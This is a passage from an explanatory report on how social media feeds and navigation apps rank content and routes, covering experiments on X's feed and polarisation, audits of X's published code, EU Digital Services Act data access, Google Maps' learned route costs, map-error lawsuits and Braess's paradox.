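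This is the field evidence closest to Russell's claim about the user's signals. People follow an account to tell the platform deliberately what to show them, and the ranked feed had influenced which accounts they followed. Even a chronological feed may not be neutral, because its content depends on follows that the ranking may have encouraged.

### Changing what the ranking promotes

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues left X's ranking on but reordered the posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that could rearrange their For You feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension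 moved these posts down for one group and added more of them for another. The researchers compared each group with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth when asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
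| Anger when asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth and anger on scales from 0 to 100. They compare the change in warmth after the experiment to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But the 95% confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. In that survey, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on emotions.

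The finding is compatible with that of Gauthier and colleagues, who found no effect on hostility between parties, because the two studies tested different changes to the feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with a chronological feed, which can also contain plenty of hostile posts, while the extension removed about nine-tenths of such posts. A feed can therefore affect hostility even if turning its ranking on or off does not.

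### Influence, engagement and control

The two experiments on X support the claim that feeds affect opinions, at least for some opinions, on that one platform and in the short term. People often fail to separate this claim from two others, that feeds affect opinions because doing so raises engagement and that owners cannot stop it.

The second claim can mean two things. A feed that promotes engaging posts may change opinions as a side effect, because some of those posts are persuasive. The X results fit this reading, since posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Russell makes the stronger argument that changing users itself increases engagement, and that the system learns to change them for this reason.

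None of these experiments tested Russell's claim. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed raised engagement and changed opinions, but people may have used X more simply because the posts were more entertaining. They did not measure whether users became more predictable. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A platform's owner could test the claim by randomly assigning users, for several months, to a feed ranked for the next click or one ranked for clicks over the long term. The owner could then check whether the second group's tastes had changed more, whether those users had become easier to predict, and whether this explained any extra clicks.

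The claim that owners cannot stop feeds from affecting opinions is the weakest of the three. Outside researchers used a browser extension to remove most hostile posts from people's feeds, and an owner could do the same without one. The effect on engagement is less clear. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change and expect any effect to be small. However, the rate at which people liked posts was 4.15% in the group with fewer hostile posts and 4.96% in its control group. That difference could be chance, but if it were real, the owner would lose about a sixth of its likes.

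A shift that nobody has identified in advance is harder for an owner to prevent. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues propose requires a model of how users' tastes change and a decision about which changes are acceptable. They use random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. For example, someone who discovers chess through her feed and comes to love it has moved away from her original tastes, so the penalty could apply to that change.

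An owner that turned off its feed's ranking would not necessarily undo the influence the ranking had already had. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, people would still follow the accounts they had found through it. To remove that influence as well, the owner would have to override choices that users had made themselves.

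## What engineers, auditors and regulators can see

Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's ranked feed shifted opinions, but could not tell which part of the ranking was responsible. It might have been the weights, the posts the retrieval step found or a pattern the model had learned. Finding out requires access to the system, and even the people who build a feed do not have a complete view of it.

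### Where the data goes

In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business warned in an internal document that the company could not keep track of how its systems used personal data. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reported on a leaked copy. The engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. They wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, and so could not confidently promise regulators that "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

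European privacy law depends on such promises. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. People had earlier given Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the company also used the numbers to suggest friends and help advertisers. It stopped after journalists and academics found out.

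A Facebook spokesperson told Vice that the document left out the company's extensive controls and so could not show that the company was breaking the law. Two employees whom Facebook made available for interview conceded that it did not have technical control over all its data, but said it had some mechanisms, such as a flag that stays attached to a person's data after they opt out of its use for advertising. The engineers who wrote the document had a reason to stress the problem because they were asking for changes, but the two employees' account is fairly close to theirs.

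The document is about data lineage, the record of where a piece of data came from and which systems it has passed through, so it is not evidence that Facebook's engineers didn't know why a post ranked highly. Better record-keeping could show whether the phone numbers ever reached the system that suggests friends. If they did, the company could still be unable to tell how much they changed its suggestions, because a complete record would show what a model was trained on but not what it had learned.

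### Putting names on what a model has learned

Researchers can now give approximate names to some of the unlabelled attributes that matrix factorisation and similar methods produce. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that they train on another model's internal numbers. It turns each embedding into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list. Training minimises this quantity:

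loss = squared rebuilding error + λ × sum of the features' activations

The second term penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then name each feature based on which films or shoppers activate it most.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, offer a reason why this should work on users. The researchers, who work at Amazon, treat each person as a mixture of behavioural modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". If an embedding is an average over a person's purchases, it should be roughly the same mixture of the modes' own embeddings:

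u ≈ Σ wₖ × dₖ

Here u is the user's embedding, dₖ is the average embedding of purchases typical of mode k, and wₖ is that mode's share of the user's behaviour.

Recovering the shares from u is harder, because different shares can produce the same u. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with dog lovers at (1, 0), new parents at (0, 1) and gardeners at (0.5, 0.5). A user at (0.7, 0.3) could be 70% dog lover and 30% new parent, or 40% dog lover and 60% gardener. Real embeddings are much longer, but they may also have to represent many more modes.

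Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore tested the method on 100,000 invented shoppers whose mixtures they knew. A language model wrote purchase histories based on 75 modes, and a transformer recommender learned from them. The sparse autoencoder found a close match for 73 of the 75 modes. It was less accurate about individuals, averaging 0.58 on a measure where 1 means the recovered mixture has the right proportions. The highest possible average for any linear method was 0.78. An engineer might learn that a model separates new parents from other shoppers, but misjudge how far a particular shopper belongs in that group.

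Kozaczuk and colleagues cite a study of language models in which autoencoders with largely random components did about as well as fully trained ones, so some apparent features may be artefacts. In their own tests, fully trained autoencoders did better, except when the embeddings were very short.

A feature's name is more convincing if changing the feature has the expected effect on the recommendations. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tried this on small transformers trained on film ratings and music listening. For each film genre, they looked for the feature that correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the model's raw units. The correlation was highest for horror (0.71) and lowest for crime (0.29). Other features matched categories outside the genre list,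 such as Japanese anime and the *Star Wars* series.

One user had been getting mostly action films and thrillers. When the researchers set the science-fiction feature to 5, every recommended film was science fiction. That value is higher than almost any in the data, and changes of more than 5 could make recommendations much less accurate. Changes of less than 2 in either direction usually reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

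Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the same internal numbers, using films labelled by genre. The average correlation rose to 0.7, so the model contained clearer information about genre than the autoencoder had extracted. An engineer who wants to check whether a feed's model encodes users' political leanings would probably do better with labelled examples. The autoencoder is more useful for finding patterns that nobody has thought to label.

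Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied a version of the method to matrix factorisation itself, using data on Amazon fashion products. They found features associated with women's products, although they had trained the system without product categories. They report that adjusting these features changed the gender balance of the recommendations but left most of each list intact. Phoenix has no reputation input to remove, but if this worked on a feed, engineers could look for a feature that tracks famous accounts and turn it down.

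None of these experiments involved a social media feed. The transformers in the film study were tiny by commercial standards, with three layers and 64 numbers to represent each step in a user's history. It is also easier to check a feature against a film's genre than against the tone of a post, which is more a matter of opinion. Even correctly naming a feature only identifies information the model represents. To find out whether that feature put one post above another, an engineer has to change it and run the ranking again, which requires a copy of the model.

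### Following X's code backwards

Outside auditors rarely have a copy of the model, or even the code around it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 studies that audited algorithms. Only one inspected source code, and it did not examine a recommender system. Their audit covers the 2025 update of X's older repository, which has about 615,000 lines of code. It does not cover the Phoenix-based system that X published separately in January 2026.

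Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, instead of trying to read the code from start to finish. For example, the code has a filter that removes posts labeled as spam, and the filter gets the label from a store of annotations made by Grok. The release doesn't include the program that produces those annotations, so they could trace the decision no further, which they call a dead-end.

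They checked which pieces of code the 2025 product could still reach, then sorted those pieces into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The discount for posts by strangers, which is 0.75 unless X has changed it |
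| III. Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's annotations to a post |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The internal table that lists "evergreen" content |

The audit found 13 dead-ends on the live path, the code that the 2025 product uses. Ten of them are in classes III and IV, including the two ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels, an entire video product that supplies a carousel in the feed, and the evergreen table. X selects some content as evergreen and has written extra retrieval routes for it, which are off by default. An auditor can see the routes but not who or what selects the content, or by which criteria. The other three dead-ends are in class II, and one of them is the set of real values for the 30 ranking weights.

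Checking whether code still runs prevented some false alarms. The release includes three older pipelines that the 2025 product no longer uses. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the release doesn't define, which would otherwise have looked like further dead ends. Some of these parameters belong to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Without the check, an auditor might have reported that X was suppressing its rivals. X may still be doing so with code it hasn't published, but the filters in the release aren't evidence of it.

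Much can remain uncertain even when the code is readable. For example, Grok labels posts by political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can record how many posts of each kind it served to a particular user. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on or whether the counts are used for advertising.

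We can only infer how far these findings apply to the system that X published in 2026. That release is more open in one respect, because X has since published the ranking weights. If the live feed uses those weights, outsiders can now work out which predicted actions X rewards. But the release gives auditors less to read, because Phoenix has replaced many of the named features that engineers used to write. Someone with the trained model could still test it on pairs of posts that differ only in their author, but would need methods like the sparse autoencoder to describe what it had learned.

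### Why a language model is harder to audit

In 2023 Twitter published the training code and eight labels for a model that classified abusive posts. It did not release the trained model, but a researcher who obtained it could have studied how the model separated abuse from ordinary rudeness. The spam filter's decisions now depend on Grok, a much larger model following instructions that X has not released. Adding a language model therefore moves decisions into the less inspectable classes.

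A label's name doesn't reveal its criteria. Using files that a third party posted online, Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's AI agent, Muse. Muse receives a message that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist", and the list includes the sites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Publishing the instructions would help. In one way they are easier to audit than an older classifier, because anyone can read a sentence that defines spam. But a model may apply that sentence in ways its author didn't expect, and may label the same post differently on a second run. X stores the first label Grok gives a post, but an auditor who reruns Grok may get a different one and be unable to reproduce the decision that removed the post. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that releasing Grok's prompts and trained model would move the labels only from class III to class II. Auditors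 would also need the stored labels.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

European law entitles outsiders to some of the missing information. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to very large platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

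Article 27 requires platforms to list their main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, which mainly helps users. Users can learn from the list that X takes predicted replies into account, but an auditor checking a post's score needs the numerical weight given to those replies. The article could still reveal hidden mechanisms. Bekavac and Mayer argue that X's evergreen routes, if switched on, would plausibly count as a main parameter that X has to disclose.

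Under Article 40, regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system. Researchers can request publicly accessible data, and those who pass a vetting process can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children. The Act does not mention source code, but its provision on non-public data does not exclude it.

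Public data has been available to researchers since 2023, but access has worked poorly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes complaints about unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Researchers who get access may not receive what ordinary users see, because each platform decides which formats, account types and historical records to include.

The procedure for non-public data is newer. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and an application portal opened in October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). Most very large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles requests for their data. It assesses the researcher and the proposal, and can then order the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes, and a mediator may step in.

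*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) gave late February 2026 as the expected date of the first decisions on applications for data. The Irish regulator issued guidance that month. The law firm Matheson later wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application.

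Applicants have to show that the data they want is necessary and proportionate, which is hard to do without knowing what the company holds. The Act and its detailed rules never define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap to narrow the word to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A request for Grok's instructions might then fail because the instructions are not data in that sense.

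The list of dead ends in X's public code could help researchers make more specific requests. They can ask X for the setting that turns Grok's filters on, or for a sample of stored labels, rather than for its algorithm. Researchers have no comparable list for TikTok because its code is not public.

### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The Commission found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that its paid blue checkmark was deceptive. None of these findings concerned how X ranks posts.

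The Commission accepted X's plan to correct the first two problems in July 2026. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and state in its terms that they may collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, welcomes the promises but doubts that they will last. He cites a tracker of researchers' applications to platforms, which had no record of X granting anyone direct access. The Board for Digital Services, an EU body that helps coordinate oversight of the Act, had judged the overall plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so little evidence of whether the plan worked will be available before 2027.

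Other duties will be harder to verify. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which cover the choice between a profiled feed and one without profiling. Platforms should present the two options equally, should not nudge users towards profiling, and should stop collecting and processing data to profile a user while she has the non-profiled feed switched on. A regulator can check the first two points by opening the app. The third requires a platform not to use certain data for a certain purpose, and Facebook's engineers said in 2021 that their company could not confidently make such promises. To check the third point, a regulator needs records of where the data goes.

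### The owners' reasons for secrecy

Companies keep their systems secret partly to stop people from gaming them. This is a good reason to withhold the exact rules of a filter. A spammer who knows that a platform blocks accounts that post more than 50 links an hour will stay within that limit. The risk of gaming is a weaker reason to withhold ranking weights. After 2018, publishers learned to provoke comments on Facebook without seeing the formula, by watching which of their posts did well. X's releases have prompted guides to getting more reach, so publication probably does encourage some gaming. But it also lets critics see what the formula rewards, and X evidently accepts both effects.

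Privacy is a strong reason to restrict access to users' histories and embeddings, and better interpretability makes it stronger. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested their method on the purchases of 5,027 American shoppers. They entered descriptions of people who had recently had a child or moved house, and the system ranked the shoppers by how well they matched. Those at the top were on average about five times as likely as a random shopper to have reported the event. Anyone with the embeddings and some example histories could run such a search. A company could use the same technique to find and remove the features that reveal sensitive facts.

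However, ranking weights and filter rules contain no personal data, so privacy is no reason to hide them. Researchers can also study users' behaviour without the data leaving the company. Knott and colleagues proposed in 2021 that companies use their own internal methods to answer questions of public interest and release only the findings. They also wanted the companies' engineers to join the discussions, which until then had mostly involved lawyers and policy staff. In 2022 the governments of the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft to test software that protects privacy during such research. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders depend on the company to run the study properly.

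The other common reason for secrecy is competition. A rival could copy a trained ranking model and avoid much of the cost of building one. It would gain far less from a list of weights, which is of little use without the users and the data. Narayanan observed that companies already describe many of their methods at conferences.

All three reasons are stronger against publishing information than against showing it to a regulator in confidence. The procedure for vetted researchers has safeguards for trade secrets and security, and applicants must disclose who funds them and how they will handle the data. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot judge from the public release whether X had a good reason for each omission. A regulator can ask X to explain the missing parts, and can then decide which need to stay secret.

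## How a navigation app picks a route, and what the driver can set

A driver tells a navigation app where she is going, while a feed has to infer what its user wants. She also finds out on arrival whether the app's estimated time was right, so its mistakes are easier to notice than a feed's. But she can't see how long the other routes would have taken, and her destination alone doesn't determine which route is best. The app's owner decides how to weigh travel time against cost and ease of driving.

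### Finding the cheapest path

Navigation apps treat the road network as a graph, a set of items and the connections between them. *DuETA* (2022), a paper on travel-time prediction at the Chinese service Baidu Maps, treats each road segment as an item and connects segments that meet at a junction. A route is a sequence of segments, usually hundreds. The app gives each segment a value, such as its predicted driving time in minutes, and searches for the route with the lowest total.

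Suppose a commuter can drive 4 minutes along a main road to a junction, then 6 more minutes to work. She can also take a toll road for 7 minutes to an exit that is 5 minutes from work. A 2-minute side street links the junction to the exit.

| Route | Normal traffic | Queue on the main road | Same queue, with a penalty on the side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 13 |
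| Main road, then side street | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Toll road | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 | 12 |

In normal traffic, the app sends the driver along the main road. If a queue adds 3 minutes to the second half of that road, the app sends her down the side street instead. If the app's owner then adds a 1.5-minute penalty to the side street, the app picks the toll road, even though it takes a minute longer than the side street. If she has told the app to avoid tolls, it still sends her down the side street.

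Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic search method, starts at the origin and repeatedly extends the path with the lowest total weight found so far, with weights here measured in minutes of travel. In normal traffic, it reaches the junction at 4 minutes, the toll-road exit at 6 by way of the side street, and work at 10. It always finds the route with the lowest total weight, as long as no segment has a negative weight. Anyone with the list of weights could repeat the search and get the same total, so this step is transparent. It is harder to determine where the weights come from.

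Route costs usually include more than travel time. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google, describes an existing set of costs that combined predicted travel time with penalties for undesirable features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Staff had tuned these penalties by hand. The penalties are the app owner's most direct control over routes, much as objective weights are the owner's most direct control over a feed.

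A factor left out of the app's calculation cannot influence the route, so an app that considers only travel time will choose the fastest route even if it is more dangerous. Researchers at Texas A&M University compared routes between five metropolitan areas and found that one with an 8% shorter travel time could carry a 23% higher risk of a crash, according to Automotive Fleet's *Study* (2022).

### Predicting travel times

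The time it takes to drive a road segment depends on the traffic when the driver reaches it, which may be half an hour after they ask for a route. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Google was then using to forecast travel times. The model is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected segments, so a queue on one segment can affect the prediction for its neighbours.

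The model works on "supersegments", which are chains of about 20 road segments that traffic typically follows. Each segment is 50 to 100 metres long on average. The inputs include speeds from the past 34 minutes and average speeds at the same time of day and week over the past 17 weeks. The model uses these to predict how long a driver will take to travel the whole chain if they enter it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes.

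To estimate the time for a full journey, the app works through the chains in order. Suppose the first takes 4 minutes. The app predicts that the second would take 5 minutes for someone who entered it now and 8 minutes for someone who entered it in 10 minutes. The driver will reach it in 4 minutes, so the app goes four-tenths of the way from the first prediction to the second and gets 6.2 minutes.

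Google's earlier models predicted the travel time for each segment separately and added up the results. In cities such as Sydney, the new model produced over 40% fewer arrival estimates with errors above a set threshold. Another system proposes the routes, and the model only estimates how long they will take.

Few people could explain why such a network predicts 6.2 minutes rather than 7, but Google can check the prediction against how long the drive took. Arriving on time also reflects what a driver wants more closely than a like reflects what a reader values.

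### Learning costs from the routes people drive

Drivers care about more than time, and they rarely say how much more. Google's researchers tried to work it out from their behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning. This method turns ordinary reinforcement learning around, starting with people's behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. For a route planner, the reward is simply the cost with a minus sign in front. The procedure has four steps:

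1. The researchers collected two weeks of de-identified trips by people using Google Maps navigation. They removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and kept 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. These recorded trips are called demonstrations.
2. Starting from the existing costs, the software predicts which roads people would take on each trip.
3. It compares the prediction with the roads they took. If the costs send 70 of 100 trips down a side street that only 40 drivers used, the software makes that street more expensive.
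4. It repeats this over many trips, until the costs reproduce the drivers' choices as well as it can make them.

The second step takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible routes. The method in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) considers many options for the next few moves and then assumes that the driver takes the best-scoring path for the rest of the way. Barnes compares this to how people plan the next hour carefully and the next five years only roughly. The horizon is the number of moves the method examines in detail. A horizon of 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than an established method that considers every route to the end.

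### What "16–24% better" means

The paper's summary reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", the proportion of trips in which the suggested route exactly matched the one the driver took. For car journeys worldwide, this match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers. Barnes calls both figures global, but the two-wheeler figure comes from only nine cities because the paper had no worldwide data for those vehicles.

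Exact matching is a strict test, since one different turn counts as a failure. A second measure divides the stretches of road that two routes share by all the stretches in either route. By this measure, average overlap for car journeys rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. Both measures assess resemblance to what drivers already do, not whether drivers arrived sooner or more safely.

Judging routes by their resemblance to the ones people drove is also slightly circular, because all the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and some of them took a road because Google Maps had suggested it. This probably made the old costs look better than they were, in which case the reported gain is too small. The new costs may also reflect some of the app's old suggestions rather than the drivers' own preferences. The paper acknowledges that the method will learn some costs that don't match what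 users really want.

In the nine cities, the researchers compared several ways of setting the costs for car journeys.

| Costs used in the search | Exact matches | Numbers learned in the worldwide version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted time only | 40.3% | none |
| Time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | none |
| Learned, simple formula | 45.5% | 3,900 |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 144,000 |
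| Learned, one number for each connection | 49.3% | 360 million |
| Neural network plus one number for each connection | 50.3% | about 360 million |

The first row shows that only about four in ten trips followed exactly the route that the software estimated to be fastest, fewer than a simple theory of driving would predict. The last rows show that most of the gain came from the largest models, which learn a separate number for every permitted move from one road segment to the next.

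### Reading a learned cost

A learned cost has no unit of its own, unlike minutes and kilometres, which anyone can check with a watch or a map. The cost may reflect hills, scenery, bad paving or a junction that people find frightening, and the software does not record which.

Different sets of costs can also explain the same behaviour. If drivers always prefer road A to road B, costs of 5 and 6 fit that preference just as well as costs of 5 and 60. The software needs extra rules to choose between them, so an engineer cannot use the gap between two costs to tell how much more drivers dislike one road than the other.

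These numbers are still easier to inspect than most of what a feed's model learns, because each belongs to a known place on the map. In Nottingham, a road was wrongly marked as private property in Google's data because of a gate, and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway because the gate is almost never closed, so the software learned a large bonus for it that outweighed the mistaken penalty. Researchers found the error by looking for places with unusually large learned values. They could see where the data was wrong, but somebody had to look at the location to find out why.

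A driver has almost no influence on these costs because everyone in a region shares them. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and a model did worse outside its own region, which suggests that preferences vary from place to place. A TikTok user can change her own feed by repeatedly skipping a topic, but each trip a driver takes to avoid a road is only one of millions.

It is unclear whether the app uses this system today, because neither the paper nor Barnes announces a launch for all users. The paper reports a large-scale application in Google Maps, and Barnes mentions live A/B experiments. He also describes a way to run the system efficiently: Google computes all the costs in advance, so the app only has to search them. The travel-time network, however, was in everyday use when Derrow-Pinion and colleagues described it.

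### The driver's settings

The main settings change the search in different ways:

- **Avoiding tolls, motorways or ferries** removes those segments or makes them very expensive.
- **Alternative routes** let the driver compare a few options and choose one herself.
- **Fuel-efficient routes** bring estimated fuel use into the comparison.
- **An added stop** forces the route through a particular place.
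- **Ignoring the advice** makes the app search again from wherever the car is.

A driver has much more control than a social media feed's user because she can ignore the app's directions and drive straight on if she dislikes the next turn. Her control over which route the app proposes is much cruder. She can exclude toll roads, but the usual menus do not let her specify that she would accept five extra minutes to avoid narrow streets.

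Google has recently added voice commands through Gemini, its AI assistant. Google's help page lists examples such as "Avoid tolls", "Show alternative routes" and "Add stop". A driver can also report traffic, construction or a broken-down car by voice. *Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling* (Google, 2026) announced in January 2026 that the assistant had been extended to people on foot and on bicycles. Two months later, *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) introduced Ask Maps, which answers questions about places in conversation.

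Most of Google's examples of voice commands are for finding a café or a charger along the way, or sending a message without touching the phone. The route commands mainly offer an easier way to reach familiar settings, which can matter on the road, where a driver can't safely search a menu. Asking the app to avoid tolls changes the same part of the search as ticking a box, and Google lists no command for changing the weight the app gives to a quiet or well-lit street.

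### How often drivers follow the advice

Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan. They filmed the road and the car's interior, recorded the app's screen, and later showed the drivers clips of the moments when they left the suggested route. The drivers began by following a recommendation in 37 trips (56.9%) and took their regular route in the other 28. Speed was the reason for choosing the recommendation in only about a fifth of those 37 trips. Familiarity was the most common consideration in choosing a route.

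Drivers who started on the recommended route often left it, at least once in 53 of the 65 trips and 153 times in total. Some of these departures had little to do with the quality of the advice, such as when drivers were looking for a parking space. In other cases, drivers avoided roads that were narrow, crowded with pedestrians or badly lit. One refused to follow a loop through small residential streets because he could see that the main road was already clear.

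The study also shows why drivers may not change a useful setting. One man wanted to skip a toll expressway because the roads were still quiet. He hadn't switched on the option to avoid tolls before setting off, and simply took a parallel road. He also usually left Waze running on his regular route because he believed the app would learn it, but after some months Waze still did not offer that route first.

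Trips in which drivers left the route took 3.1 minutes longer on average than the app had estimated for the original recommendation. But leaving the route may not have made these trips slower. The results varied so widely that the true average difference could be zero, and nobody drove the recommended route at the same time to check the app's estimate. With only 17 participants, the study is better evidence of why people override an app than of how often drivers in general do so.

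In a survey of 1,601 British drivers by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 91% used satellite navigation at least occasionally. Of those who ignore directions to find a quicker way, 84% said that it worked, according to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*. None of the drivers in Samson and Sumi's study thought that leaving the suggested route had made a trip longer. But drivers who leave the route never learn how long it would have taken, so they have no good way to judge whether they saved time.

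Even a record of every journey would not directly show how often drivers follow an app's advice, because some would have taken the recommended route anyway. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), a mathematical study of how a planner could learn whether people follow its advice, assumes that those who reject a recommendation take a familiar or direct route instead. A trip then reveals something about compliance only when the recommendation differs from that route. If 100 commuters drive the recommended road and 80 would have taken it anyway, the app has influenced at most 20 of them, and a city needs that smaller number to know how much traffic the app diverts.

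### When the map is wrong

Even a correct search can produce a dangerous route if the map is wrong. On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after his car went off a bridge into Snow Creek. The bridge had collapsed nearly a decade earlier. His family sued Google for negligence a year later, claiming that he was following Google Maps directions and that the company had known about the collapse, according to Schoenbaum (2023). The map still treated the bridge as an ordinary road segment, so the search could include it in a route.

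No setting in the app would have shown Paxson the error. Another Hickory resident had tried to correct it in September 2020 with the app's "suggest an edit" feature. Schoenbaum reports that the court filing includes an email from that November in which Google confirmed it had received the resident's report and was reviewing the change. According to the lawsuit, the company took no further action. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

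Google could have removed the bridge from its map, but others could also have prevented the crash. The bridge was on a private road and had worried neighbours since 2013, according to WCNC, a local television station. The lawsuit also names a local businessman and two companies as the owners of the bridge and the land near it, WACB reports. *Google Maps Lawsuit Alleges Inaccurate Map Killed Philip Paxson* describes the bridge as unmarked and without a barricade. A barrier would have protected every driver, including those who weren't using an app. These are claims in a lawsuit, and a court would have to decide who was responsible.

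Learning from drivers can correct some errors of this kind. In Spokane, Washington, Google's map wrongly showed a stretch of road as open when flexible posts blocked it, but the software learned a penalty for that stretch that was high enough for the search to avoid it. Such corrections depend on traffic. The software learned about the Nottingham gate because many people drove past it, but a quiet private road produces few trips, so the software may have little to learn from before somebody gets hurt. In such places a resident's report may be the best evidence available, so it is important that somebody acts on it.

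Reports can fail to get a map error fixed even when the error is easy to confirm. In WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’*, residents of Wingate, North Carolina, said they had repeatedly tried to get a private dead-end road taken off the map. They said an ambulance trying to reach a patient kept driving up the road until they led the crew another way. A farmer, Olin Austin, had a similar problem with delivery drivers on a private road across his land. The station's reporter tested both roads and found that Google still sent drivers down them.

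Less serious errors seem to be common. In the RAC survey, 19% of drivers said a sat-nav had sent them into a dead end that was hard to reverse out of, and 11% said it had sent them the wrong way down a one-way street, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Sat-navs raise risk of head-on collision for 10% of drivers*. These figures count drivers who remember at least one such mistake, so they don't measure the risk on a given trip.

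A driver notices these mistakes at once and can usually recover by turning round. The people who live on the road have to wait for someone else to change the map. Austin had put up a sign that read "Road Closed Do Not Enter", but Google's directions still included the route across his farm when the reporter checked.

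## How route advice moves traffic, and what cities can do about it

Drivers who follow a navigation app's advice are part of the traffic it routes them through. Each car slightly slows the others on its road, so the best route for one driver depends on where everyone else goes. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) therefore treats driving across a city as a game, meaning a situation where the result of each person's choice depends on the choices of others. Even if an app gives every driver the best route for her, their combined choices can still leave the city with bad traffic.

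### Braess's shortcut

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers make the same trip and can go through either of two places, A or B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and each trip takes 65 minutes.

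Then a free shortcut opens from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, which saves her almost 25. Other drivers copy her. Once all 4,000 have switched, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because a trip on one narrow road and one wide road would take 85 minutes.

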